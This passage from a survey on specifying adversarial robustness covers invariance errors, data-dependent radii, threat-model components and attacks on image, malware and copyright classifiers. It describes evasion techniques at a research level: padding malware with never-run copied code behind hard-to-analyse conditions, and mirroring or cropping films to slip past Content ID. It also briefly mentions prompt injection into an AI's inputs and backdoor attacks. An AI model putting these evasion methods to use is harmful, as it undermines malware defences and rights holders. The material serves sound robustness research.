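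A network can provably keep the same label under every change up to a given size and still be wrong, because some of those changes alter the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a valid proof that it keeps the original label on 87% of test digits under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 images altered automatically at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

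The researchers also trained a series of networks with increasing ε. The larger the ε, the less often the network agreed with people, and even networks trained with ε below 0.1 agreed with them less often than an undefended one did. A network trained at 0.3 classified 92% of digits correctly under PGD at 0.3, but only 7% at 0.4. Training therefore makes a network harmfully insensitive to some changes larger than ε, even though it mostly protects only against attacks within ε. Choosing a small ε is thus less of a safeguard against this insensitivity than it seems.

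Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the failure because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and mostly clear. In these images, a crude feature such as the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and small perturbations hardly change that number. People do not define an 8 that way, but a model that does will seldom misclassify the test images as a result. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made the robust networks agree with people more often, though still less often than the undefended network did.

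### Evidence from other tasks

MNIST is an extreme case, because defenders there use a much larger ε than on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit of 8/255 was supposed to be too small to change an image's class. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* tested this on the 2,629 attacked images that the leading network got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled each image, and the researchers judged 727 invalid because too few of the four recognised the original class. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same class as the network instead of the original one, but corrupted-instance risk still counts the network's answers as errors. Excluding all the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

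The panel was only three colleagues, but by their judgement 72% of the network's errors were real. The study could not have found invariance-based errors, because these would be among the 7,371 attacked images on which the network kept the original label, and the researchers assumed that people would label all of those correctly.

Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, avoided relying on human judgement by choosing a task with provable answers. Their networks are given points joined by links of different weights and must find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points. Attaching extra points through a single link never changes which of the original links belong to the solution, but attaching them through two links can remove one of the original links from it, and an exact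 algorithm checks whether this happens.

Dong and Qin trained a network to ignore single-link attachments. Such attachments wrongly changed the network's answer in 2.91% of cases before the training and in 0.52% to 2.02% afterward, depending on the training method. Accuracy on unaltered inputs barely changed. But the network's response rate to two-link attachments that changed the correct answer fell from 97.6% to between 66.0% and 79.0%. The network still responded to about 99.5% of changes in the cost of an existing link, so a tester who checked only those changes would have concluded that the training had done no harm. To find this failure, testers need changes that alter the correct answer but resemble the ones the model has learned to ignore.

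The task itself did not force this trade-off. When Dong and Qin split each input into parts that cannot affect each other and ran the original network on each part separately, all the wrong changes disappeared and the response rate was 98.1%. This required knowing exactly which parts of the input matter to which answers, which nobody knows for photographs.

All these experiments concern changes of limited size or a known form. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes that leave the model's answer the same, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small perturbations helps against them.

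### Radii that vary with the input

If every fixed radius is wrong somewhere, the radius could vary. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, start with a case in which only two inputs are possible. The inputs are equally likely, have different labels, and lie less than r apart. A perfectly accurate model has a corrupted-instance risk of 1, because an attacker can move either point to the other. A model that gives both points the same label has a risk of 1/2. Minimising this risk therefore favours the model that is wrong half the time.

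A small enough radius limits the loss of accuracy. Chowdhury and Urner proved that if at most a fraction η of inputs lies within distance r of the boundary between the classes, the model with the lowest corrupted-instance risk is at most η less accurate than the best possible model. But a radius that is safe where the classes are close together is too small where they are far apart. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) independently makes the same point.

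Chowdhury and Urner, who later expanded the argument in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022), set the radius from the data. Let ρ(x) be the distance from a training point x to the nearest training point with a different label. The model then has to give the correct label throughout the ball

B(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ < k · ρ(x) }, with k ≤ 1/2

Two points with different labels at distance d each get a radius of at most d/2, so their balls cannot overlap and the requirements never contradict each other. In one of their examples, two pairs of points with different labels lie 0.2 and 1.1 apart. With k = 1/2, the radii are 0.1 for the close pair and 0.55 for the distant one, whereas a uniform radius could not exceed 0.1.

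With plenty of data, ρ(x) in the threshold example approaches |x|, the distance to the true boundary. The flawless model then has a risk of 0, as it should. The risk of the model with its threshold at 0.1 depends heavily on k. At k = 1/2 it fails for x between 0 and 0.2, a risk of 0.10, and at k = 1 it fails for every positive x, a risk of 0.50.

The repair assumes, among other things, that the training data show where the classes meet. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that differently labelled images in standard collections are well separated, and concluded that a model could in principle be both accurate and robust on them. But the classes may look separated only because nobody collected the images in between. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large version of MNIST might not contain their altered digits. Radii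 based on such data could be too large, and would then train the model to make invariance-based errors.

The method also still relies on a norm, so a pineapple and faint noise count the same if they are equally far away. Chowdhury and Urner proved that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on points sampled from the balls still becomes accurate as data accumulate, provided each input has one definite label. But the number of examples that guarantees this grows faster than exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the guarantee is impractical for images.

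Other fixes change different parts of the definition. *Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) sets the perturbation radius for each input to the largest one at which the current model's answer is provably constant, up to a fixed limit. This improves accuracy by requiring a smaller radius where the model is weak, but the radius depends on the model's ability, not on where the correct label changes. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* argues that the usual error measure wrongly rewards constant answers, and proposes that a model's output should change along with the correct one.

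### Obtaining the correct labels

Error-region risk is the only one of the three that measures mistakes on the inputs an attacker submits, and Diochnos and colleagues recommend it as the default. But to compute it, testers need the correct label of every input in T(x). Tramèr and colleagues needed forty people to label a few hundred digits, and adversarial training would need far more labels than people could supply. A second model could label the inputs instead, but its mistakes would become part of the definition, and if it made none, the defender could use it as the classifier.

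Diochnos and colleagues separate the definition of risk from the way researchers estimate it, and corrupted-instance risk can still serve as an estimate. Whenever the correct label is constant on T(x), the two risks agree about x, so

| error-region risk − corrupted-instance risk | ≤ share of inputs x for which the correct label varies within T(x)

Researchers can estimate this share on a sample. For ℓ∞ changes to MNIST digits, hand-made attacks put it at 26% or more for ε = 0.3 and 88% or more for ε = 0.4, so robust accuracy measured at 0.4 is almost no evidence of correctness. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the attack turned about 3% of the test images into what most of the small panel saw as another class. All of these figures are minimums because they include only the label changes that were found. At ε = 0.4, a person with an image editor found more than twice as many as the program did, and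 the CIFAR-10 attack was not designed to find them.

Some inputs have no correct label. Tramèr and colleagues put images that are not recognisable digits into a separate class and did not count them as invariance-based errors. Even so, for more than a tenth of the ℓ0 images, fewer than 70% of people agreed on any one digit. Requiring 60% or 90% agreement would have produced a different set of errors. People can also be fooled, especially when they have little time, and their answers are then a poor guide to the correct label. Test organisers can leave out disputed images, as the bird-or-bicycle contest did by relying on human judges, but an attacker can still submit them.

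The problem is smaller when a test can replace opinion in deciding the correct answer. An exact algorithm computes the answer in Dong and Qin's task, and an analyst can run altered malware to see whether it still does harm. Running the malware takes time and can miss behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, but the result does not depend on how closely the altered program resembles the original.

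## What a full specification of an attack has to state

A full threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted actions and budget, and the order in which attacker and defender act. Papers on small perturbations can usually state theirs in a paragraph. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), for example, the attacker wants either any wrong label or a chosen one, knows everything about the model and its defence, cannot touch the training data, and may add a perturbation of norm at most ε. The paragraph can be this short because, with a norm ball, nobody has to ask which input the attacker would choose to start from, what another attempt requires, or who decides whether the altered input is still valid. For a spammer or a film pirate, the answers to these questions largely determine whether an attack works.

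### The parts of a threat model

An attacker's goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack), such as getting a phone to accept a thief's face as its owner's. A targeted success is also an untargeted success, so no model can truly be more robust against untargeted attackers than against targeted ones. Gilmer and colleagues found published results that reported greater robustness against untargeted attackers. They call this hardness inversion and treat it as a sign that the evaluation missed some attacks. The same check works for the attacker's knowledge, since a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can.

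A full specification has to state what the attacker knows, including what they know about the defence. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of AI systems that predict the consequences of actions, classifies a test of one fixed perturbation against one fixed defence as non-adaptive. Such a test cannot support a claim of robustness against an attacker who knows the defence or can try again.

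A full specification has to state whether the attacker is given a starting input, chooses one, or has none, because this can change how easily the attack succeeds. For example, if a copyright filter misses one film in a hundred, a pirate who needs to upload a particular film will usually fail, but one who will settle for any film needs only about a hundred tries.

The budget limits the attacker's effort, including queries, time, money and accounts, while the radius ε limits only how much the input changes. A social media site might ban a user for the first prohibited image it detects, and a search that needs a hundred queries would then be useless even against a weak classifier.

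A full specification has to state whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker must first commit to a method that ignores the defender's model, that method always produces the same distribution of inputs, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. If the defender moves first, the attacker can study the finished model and tailor inputs to it. Many early papers on detecting adversarial examples left the order unclear. Carlini and a co-author then broke several of the detectors by letting the attacker move second, and Gilmer and colleagues suggest that clearer rules might have avoided this cycle of detectors being proposed and then broken. The two sides may also take repeated turns, each adjusting to the other's last move, as in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026).

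Finally, somebody has to judge whether an altered input is valid. In *S1-Evo* (2026), an AI model makes decisions from a record that mixes trusted facts with outside text, such as a support ticket. The attacker may only add a misleading passage before or after that text. The altered input x′ is valid, written V(x, x′), if the passage is within the length limit, the original text is unchanged, and the right decision stays the same. A program can check the length and the wording, but the researchers had to audit whether the right decision had changed.

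### The attack space

The permitted actions determine the attack space T(x), the set of inputs the attacker may submit in place of x. The norm ball is one of many possible attack spaces. The table compares three attack spaces for a 32 × 32 colour image.

| Attack space | T(x) contains | What the attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Norm ball | Every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε | 3,072 numbers, subject to a joint limit |
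| Rotation range | x turned by any angle from −30° to 30° | One angle |
| Sticker region | Every x′ that matches x outside one 5 × 5 square | One of 784 positions for the square, and 75 numbers without a limit |

Small norm balls, rotations and stickers allow different sets of changes, none of which contains another. A rotated image usually lies far outside a small norm ball, a sticker can turn black pixels white, and a faint change to every pixel is neither a rotation nor a sticker.

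T(x) need not depend on x. A spammer who composes messages from scratch can submit anything in some set S of working advertisements, so T(x) = S for every spam message x. Robust accuracy on spam is then 100% if the filter catches everything in S and 0% if it misses a single message, so every realistic filter would score 0%. For such attackers, the number of attempts needed to find a miss is a more useful measure, and the budget matters more than the attack space.

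### The single-attack game

*Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) combines the attack space with an order of play and a condition for winning. Its single-attack game, adapted from earlier work, has five steps.

1. The defender, who knows T, chooses a defence algorithm, such as adversarial training on inputs from T.
2. The attacker chooses an attack procedure P, which must always return an input in T(x). The attacker may study the defence algorithm first.
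3. The defender runs the algorithm on the training data to produce a model M.
4. After deployment, P receives each test input x, its label y and the model M, and returns an altered input. The defender measures M's error on it.
5. The defender wins if, with high probability, both of these hold:

average of ℓ( M(P(x, y, M)), y ) ≤ δr

average of ℓ( M(x), y ) ≤ δc

Here ℓ is a loss that compares the model's answer with the label. If it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the averages are error rates. The thresholds δr and δc are the highest acceptable error rates with and without an attack. The leading network on the main CIFAR-10 list has an error rate of 26.3% under attack and 6.3% without one. It meets both thresholds if δr is 30% and δc is 10%, but misses δr if both are 10%. T(x) normally contains x itself, so the worst-case error is at least as high as the error without an attack,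 and δc matters only when it is lower than δr.

Dai and colleagues distinguish the ideal attack, which finds the worst input in T(x), from the procedure P that approximates it. A defender can therefore win only because P is too weak to find that input. The game measures corrupted-instance risk, which compares the model's prediction on the attacked input with the correct label of the original x, so it is fair only if T(x) excludes inputs whose correct label has changed.

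The attacker in this game has to use a random test input and can make unlimited queries. The defender knows the attack type in advance, and a loss ends the game. Dai and colleagues object most to this last feature because real defenders can update a model after an attack. They propose games in which attack types change over time.

### Five classes of permitted action

Gilmer and colleagues sort attack spaces into five classes by what the attacker must preserve. The table gives a real system for each class except the first.

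| Class | What the attacker may submit | Real system |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A version of a given input that people cannot tell from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Any version of a given input that keeps its content | Filters that look for pirated streams of pay-per-view boxing |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | A voice assistant, such as Amazon's Echo, that hears a doctored advertisement |
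| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or does the required job | Spam filters and malware detectors |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Face recognition on a stolen iPhone X |

The classes cannot be ranked on a single scale from strict to loose. A content-preserving change can look very suspicious, as when someone films a video playing on a television screen, and a non-suspicious input need not preserve any particular content.

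The class also depends on who could notice the attack. The voice assistant belongs in the third row only if its owner is in the room and the device does not confirm commands aloud. In an empty house, the attacker can play any noise that works. Similarly, a banned visitor needs a natural-looking disguise to get past face-recognition cameras only if guards are also on patrol.

A human observer may be on the attacker's side, the defender's side, or neither. Viewers of a pirated boxing match help the attacker by tolerating a poor picture, while a guard works for the defender. When someone posts intimate pictures to harass the person in them, the people who see the pictures are on neither side. A specification that requires an image to "look acceptable" therefore has to state who must find it acceptable.

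Physical limits are separate from limits on content. The phone thief has no restriction on content, but has to build an object that the phone's camera and depth sensor will both accept as the owner's face.

### Programs and their feature vectors

Malware authors belong to the fourth class, and their attacks need the most detailed specification. A malware detector usually classifies a feature vector x = φ(z), a list of numbers that a feature mapping φ computes from the program z. For example, DREBIN, a detector for Android apps, uses a list of zeros and ones that records whether an app contains particular permissions, web addresses and other components. Much early research attacked the feature vector. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) formalised attacks on the program itself, which they call problem-space attacks.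 Their definition has four constraints, which the table illustrates with their own attack on DREBIN.

| Constraint | General requirement | The attack on DREBIN |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker's tools can make the edits | A tool copies code from harmless apps into the malware and only ever adds code |
| Preserved function | The altered program passes the same tests as the original | The copied code sits behind a condition that is always false, so it never runs |
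| Plausibility | A person who inspects the program would take it for a real one | The code comes from real apps, and each piece may add at most one permission |
| Resistance to preprocessing | Automatic cleaning before classification does not undo the attack | The condition is written so that cleaning software cannot easily tell that it is always false |

The constraints interact, because a change that preserves the malware's function can be easy for a defender to remove. Putting the new code behind a condition that is always false preserves function, but software that deletes unreachable code could remove the whole attack, so the condition has to be hard to analyse. An earlier attack only added entries to an app's list of declared components and permissions, which preserved function perfectly, but a defender could remove the unused permissions.

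If s is a sequence of edits, the four constraints define an attack space:

T(z) = { s(z) : s uses available transformations, and s(z) preserves function, is plausible and survives preprocessing }

The attacker searches this set for a program with a low malware score. The attacker can use gradients to find a feature vector x + δ that scores lower, but there may be no working program with those features.

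A gradient attack may produce a feature vector that no file can have. For example, if a detector records a file's length and the number of text strings in it, the attack might set the length to zero and leave forty strings. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) therefore treats part of the feature space as unreachable by any change to the program.

Even if a program with the right vector exists, it may no longer work. *Tarallo* (2025) attacks detectors that read the sequence of requests a program makes to the operating system. Deleting a request could break the malware, so the attacker may only add requests, even if deleting one would lower the detector's score.

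Even an edit that works usually changes other features too. Adding one function call may require importing the code that the call depends on. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features, η, so the attacker who aims for x + δ gets

φ(s(z)) = x + δ + η

*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi et al., 2026) gives an example in which an attacker who looked only at the weight of each feature would choose the wrong edit. One edit hides the feature that counts most towards a malware verdict but adds another incriminating feature, so the score doesn't change. Another edit targets a less important feature and lowers the score by 0.5.

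None of this arises for an image uploaded directly, because the attacker can set each pixel independently and any list of permitted pixel values is an image. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a successful attack on the program requires a successful attack on its feature vector. An attack on the vector is also sufficient if each permitted change to the vector can be produced by some valid edit to the program, which is rarely true of software. A detector that withstands every permitted change to its feature vectors is therefore safe against real programs too, but a successful attack on the vectors may pose no real threat. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that a detector might catch every working variant of a piece of malware, in which case no search algorithm could find one that evades it.

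The requirement that a program keep its function is the hardest to verify, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically. Pierazzi and colleagues instead define equivalence by a set of tests. Every app their attack produced evaded both DREBIN and a version of it hardened against attacks, and producing one usually took minutes. These results exclude apps on which the copying tool crashed. To check that the others kept their function, the researchers relied on the false condition and on a test of whether the altered apps would install and run, which they acknowledged was basic.

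Scano and colleagues reviewed ten attacks on Android detectors, including this one, and concluded that none had a reliable test of preserved behaviour. An app can start normally after an edit has broken the hidden service that steals data. They ran the original and the altered app on a real phone with the same simulated taps, then compared error logs and calls to sensitive functions. They used a phone because much modern malware detects emulators. By this standard, earlier work had substantially overestimated the success of its attacks. Their own attack still worked under this stricter test, roughly halving the number of detections by the commercial scanners on VirusTotal.

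### The NIST taxonomy

The US standards agency NIST (2025) covers a much wider range of attacks in its taxonomy AI 100-2. For systems that classify or predict, it sorts attacks along four dimensions:

- the stage at which the attack happens, either training or deployment
- the attacker's objective, which may be to disrupt the service, cause wrong outputs or extract private information
- the attacker's capabilities, namely control of training data, the model, test data or source code, access to queries, and any limit on control over training labels
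- the attacker's knowledge, which may be full (white-box), minimal (black-box) or partial (grey-box)

An attack with adversarial examples, which NIST calls evasion, takes place at deployment, aims to cause wrong outputs and requires control of test data. A backdoor attack, in which the attacker plants a trigger during training and uses it later, generally requires control of training data as well. The definitions of Gilmer et al., Dai et al. and Pierazzi et al. do not cover backdoor attacks or the theft of private training data.

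NIST's categories are much coarser for evasion. An attacker who adds invisible noise to a film and one who crops it act at the same stage, with the same objective, the same capabilities and possibly the same knowledge. The four dimensions do not include the starting point, the order of play or the judge of validity. NIST does mention that altered text must keep its meaning and that altered programs must respect their application's constraints, but it does not use these requirements to classify attacks.

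NIST's taxonomy describes adversarial examples as similar to an original sample, for instance according to a distance metric, but some of the real cases it cites do not fit this description. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Pictures of other people do not fit the description because they are not slightly altered pictures of the attacker. The taxonomy helps identify which kinds of attack a system faces, but a tester needs a more detailed specification to measure robustness against any of them.

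### A specification for a copyright filter

YouTube's Content ID compares uploaded videos with works that rights holders have registered. Such systems typically reduce each work to fingerprints, which are short numerical summaries that a computer can match quickly. According to YouTube, automatic detection produced over 99% of Content ID claims in the second half of 2023. Van der Sar (2026) reports in *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* that the system processed a record 2.5 billion claims that year. Many films still get through. The advertising analysts Adalytics found more than 9,000 alleged violations with over 250 million views in total, according to TechSpot.

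Small perturbations can fool these filters. In *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems*, Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019) built a neural network that imitated a published method of fingerprinting music. They used its gradients to alter 30-second extracts from two hit songs within an ℓ∞ limit. With large enough perturbations, the extracts got past both Content ID and another commercial system, although the researchers had no access to the internals of either.

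A New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer describes film pirates who mirrored or cropped the picture, added clips of ordinary people to the end of a film, or uploaded a film and removed it the same day. The table specifies such a pirate's attack, with illustrative budget figures, and marks what the usual norm-ball definition leaves out.

| Part | Film pirate | Norm-ball definition |
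|---|---|---|
| Goal | Attract a large audience before anyone removes the film | Left out: only a wrong label counts |
| Knowledge | Published fingerprinting methods, and whether earlier uploads survived | Usually full knowledge of the model |
| Starting point | Any copy of any film the pirate chooses | Left out: a random test input |
| Permitted actions | Mirror, crop, recolour, film a screen or add footage, as long as people will still watch | Left out, except for changes of norm at most ε |
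| Budget | Twenty uploads, five accounts and a day's editing | Left out: only the change has a limit |
| First move | The platform installs its filter, then the pirate edits | The same |
| Repetition | The pirate learns from each upload, and the platform can update its filter | Left out: a single round |
| Judge of validity | A panel of viewers for watchability, and ownership records for the right to upload | Left out: a formula measures the change |

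The attack space is then

T(x) = { x′ : permitted edits turn x into x′, and at least 80% of the panel would watch x′ as the film x }

Increasing ε could not turn the norm ball into this set, because mirroring, like shifting an image, is a very large change in any norm. Adding clips changes the number of frames, so x′ − x is undefined.

The specification also has to state the pirate's goal, because a match does not always defeat the pirate. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that rights holders chose to earn advertising money from over 90% of their 2024 claims instead of removing the video. A pirate who wants an audience may therefore still succeed after a match, but one who wants the advertising money does not. A pirate who deletes the film after a few hours may only need the filter to take longer than that to find a match.

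To complete the game, the platform has to choose δr, the share of pirated films it can tolerate missing, and δc, its tolerance for mistakes on ordinary videos. Saadatpanah and colleagues note that nearly all uploads are legitimate, so a filter cannot flag uncertain matches, and its designers have to tune it cautiously. This makes it easier for the pirate to evade. Disputes are a poor guide to the rate of false matches. Uploaders won over 65% of them in 2024, but typically because the claimant withdrew or failed to reply in time, and they disputed only 0.54% of automated claims.

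### Four tests of a specification

A useful attack space includes the attacks people really use and excludes inputs whose correct answer has changed. A program must also be able to search it, and a third party must be able to check a claimed success. The table shows whether three possible attack spaces for the film pirate meet these requirements.

| Attack space | Includes real attacks | Right answer unchanged | Allows search | Third party can check |
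|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 in each frame | Hardly any | Yes | Yes, with gradients | Yes, by computer |
| Mirroring, cropping by up to 20% and adding up to ten minutes of footage | Several | Almost always | Yes, by trying combinations | Yes, by computer |
| Any edit after which the panel would still watch the film | Nearly all | Usually | Only in part | Only with a panel |

Widening the attack space to include more real attacks can also add inputs whose correct classification is different. Suppose pirates begin to post films as a series of short extracts. The attack space should then include short extracts, but a critic may lawfully show one in a review, and the filter should allow it. Requiring extracts in the attack space to be at least ten minutes long would exclude most reviews, but it would also exclude pirated films posted in nine-minute pieces. Length alone can't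 separate the two cases, and a judge who considers the purpose of each video would be far too slow for an automatic search.

A search of a realistic space might try a million edits, too many for a panel of viewers to judge, so researchers might train a model to predict the panel's answers. The search could then find videos that fool this model but that nobody would watch. Gilmer and colleagues recognised this problem for images, where some of the best measures of whether two images have similar content rely on deep neural networks, whose robustness is in question.

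A check that is easy to repeat may accept the wrong inputs. Anyone can install an altered app and see whether it opens, but broken malware can pass this test and be counted as a successful attack. Comparing the app's behaviour with the original's on a phone catches more failures but takes more equipment and time. Publishing the materials would help others to check, but none of the ten earlier attacks that Scano and colleagues reviewed came with its test code. Copyright prevented Saadatpanah and colleagues from releasing their altered hit songs, so they released a public-domain song altered with the same settings. Listeners can use it to judge how the changes sound, but not to confirm that the two hits got past Content ID.

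Researchers can ease these conflicts by specifying a broad attack space that describes the real threat and a smaller one inside it that a program can search and check. For the film pirate, the broad space could be the third row of the table and the smaller one the second row, with the limits on editing set so that viewers would accept every result. Robust accuracy on the smaller space is then an upper bound on robust accuracy against the real threat. A high score doesn't show how the model would handle attacks outside the smaller space, such as a film of a television screen.

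## Attack spaces built from transformations, perception and data

A program can search an attack space only if someone has defined it precisely. For edits such as rotating or recolouring a picture, researchers can write a formula and limit its settings. For fog or a change of lighting, they can learn the formula from examples. Two other approaches limit the result of the edit, whatever the edit was. One limits how different the new image looks, as measured by a neural network, and the other limits how far the input has moved towards another class.

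### Limiting the transformation instead of the pixels

Let A be a transformation that takes an image x and a list of settings δ and returns an altered image. The attack space is

T(x) = { A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

The norm ball is the case A(x, δ) = x + δ, where the settings δ are the pixel changes. For a rotation, δ is an angle, and ε limits the angle regardless of how much the pixels change. Shifting a striped image by one pixel is a large change in any pixel norm, but a small one when δ is the shift distance. The table describes five transformations of a 32 × 32 colour image.

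| Transformation | Settings δ | Number of settings | What ε limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm ball | A change to each number | 3,072 | The size of the change |
| Rotation and translation | One angle and two shifts | 3 | The angle and the shifts |
| Pixel flow | A displacement for each pixel | 2,048 | The displacements |
| Colour function | A new colour for each of 15,625 reference colours | 46,875 | The change to each colour |
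| Wasserstein distance | The brightness moved from each pixel to each other pixel | About 1 million per colour channel | Brightness moved × distance |

If the image varies smoothly with δ, an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ and run PGD on δ. Adversarial training then works as before, with A(x, δ) in place of x + δ. The limit on δ must still be low enough to preserve the correct label, since a 6 rotated by 180° is a 9.

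### Rotation and translation

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, studied the simplest of these attacks. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

They allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. They searched this space in three ways. The first ran 200 steps of PGD on the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts. The second tried ten random combinations and kept the worst. The third tried all 775 combinations on a grid of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts. The table shows the accuracy of networks with ordinary training.

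| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| PGD, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Ten random combinations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 combinations | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

PGD is very hard to beat inside a norm ball, but on rotations and shifts it did worse than ten random guesses. Testing with PGD alone would have put the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy at 62.7%, when the true figure was at most 2.8%. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift to find out why. The plots for photographs had many separate peaks, most of them low, and the plots for MNIST had large flat areas where the gradient is uninformative. The angles that fooled a network often fell into several separate ranges.

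Grid search works because there are only three settings. With ten settings and five values for each, the grid would have nearly 10 million points per image, so attacks with more settings have to use gradients instead.

Engstrom and colleagues tested whether the errors occurred because rotating an image pushes its corners out of the frame. They added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view and trained networks on the bordered images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell to 6.6% under the grid search.

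Adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks gave little protection against rotations and shifts. Under the grid search, it raised accuracy from 2.8% to 6.0% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 26.0% to 1.2% on MNIST. Training on randomly rotated and shifted images worked much better on CIFAR-10, where accuracy reached 58.9%, but barely helped on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random combinations of rotation and shift raised accuracy to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet. Combining this kind of training with a vote among randomly transformed copies of each image gave the best results, 82% and 56%. The figures without voting are safer to rely on, for the same reason that RobustBench excludes randomized models.

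The main weakness of this attack space is that it is small. A model that withstands every rotation and shift may still fail on a slightly warped image.

### Pixel flow

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, let every pixel move separately. Each pixel in the new image takes its value from a displaced point in the original:

x′(u, v) = x(u + Δu, v + Δv)

When that point falls between pixels, the program takes a weighted average of the four nearest. With unlimited displacements, an attacker could rearrange the picture into almost anything, so the search minimises

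attack loss + τ × sum over neighbouring pixels p, q of √( (Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)² )

The attack loss is low when the network gives the wrong label that the attacker wants. The second term penalises differences in how neighbouring pixels move, so it is zero when the whole picture shifts together. L-BFGS, a standard optimiser, carries out the search.

The attack fooled undefended CIFAR-10 networks about 99% of the time. Against networks adversarially trained on ℓ∞ attacks, it succeeded 28% to 50% of the time, depending on the network and the images, compared with 1% to 23% for two attacks that change pixel values directly. In a human study, 93 people saw an original photograph and its altered version side by side for two seconds and chose which looked more realistic. They chose the altered one in 47% of trials, close to the 50% expected if they could not tell the difference.

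The main problem is that the penalty discourages distortion without forbidding any, so it defines no fixed attack space T(x) over which to compute robust accuracy. If the attack succeeds equally often against two networks but needs twice the distortion for one of them, the success rates do not show the difference. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) fixes this by replacing the penalty with a hard limit on the displacements, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. It also reports that, whatever the value of τ, flow attacks tend to shuffle pixels within small regions rather than bend the shapes in the picture as a whole. An attack meant to imitate a change of geometry may therefore behave partly like local noise.

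### Colour functions

An attacker can also keep every pixel in place and change the colours. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, apply one function f to the whole image:

A(x, f) = ( f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(xₙ) )

Here xᵢ is the colour of pixel i, so two pixels of the same colour always receive the same new colour. This preserves edges and shading, so people notice it less than separate changes of the same size to each pixel. Laidlaw and Feizi could therefore let each colour value change by up to 0.1, or about 25/255, three times the usual ℓ∞ limit. Their program stores new colours for a grid of reference colours, interpolates the rest, and uses PGD to adjust the stored colours.

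Using a single function restricts the attacker less than it seems to, because the function has many more settings than a small image has pixel values. If all 1,024 pixels of a small photograph have clearly different colours, an arbitrary f could change them almost independently, and by more than the usual norm ball allows. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore also require f to change similar colours in similar ways. They define this requirement as a hard limit but replace it with a penalty in the search, as in the pixel-flow attack.

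They trained networks on CIFAR-10 against several attacks and tested each network on the others.

| Adversarial training against | No attack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Colour | Pixel flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.2% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| ℓ∞ | 84.8% | 30.6% | 50.6% | 16.0% |
| Colour | 88.7% | 5.7% | 45.8% | 3.6% |
| Pixel flow | 82.7% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 26.2% |

The ℓ∞-trained network withstood the colour attack better than the network trained against that attack. Training against pixel flow gave hardly any protection from the other two attacks. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that this is because ℓ∞ and colour attacks both change pixel values in place, whereas flow moves content around. Converting images to greyscale is a weak defence against recolouring because the attack can also change how light or dark a colour is. A greyscale network with no other defence fell to 4.1% accuracy.

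Some of the colour changes that the attack permits are easy to spot. When it measured changes in standard red, green and blue values, it produced bright green patches. Laidlaw and Feizi switched to CIELUV, a colour system in which equal distances look roughly equally large to people. Even then, if the grid had too many brightness levels, the attack might turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple. People would notice this change, but the correct label would still be "car". For a classifier that sorts ripe fruit from unripe, though, a colour change could also alter the correct label.

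An attacker can apply one transformation after another. Suppose the attacker dims a picture by 10%, then brightens one pixel by 0.03. The dimming changes a pixel at 0.8 to 0.72, which puts the picture outside the usual ℓ∞ ball, and uniform dimming alone can't produce the brightened pixel. Laidlaw and Feizi proved that such combinations generally allow images that neither attack allows alone. When they combined the colour, flow and ℓ∞ attacks, every network they tested had an accuracy of at most 5.7%.

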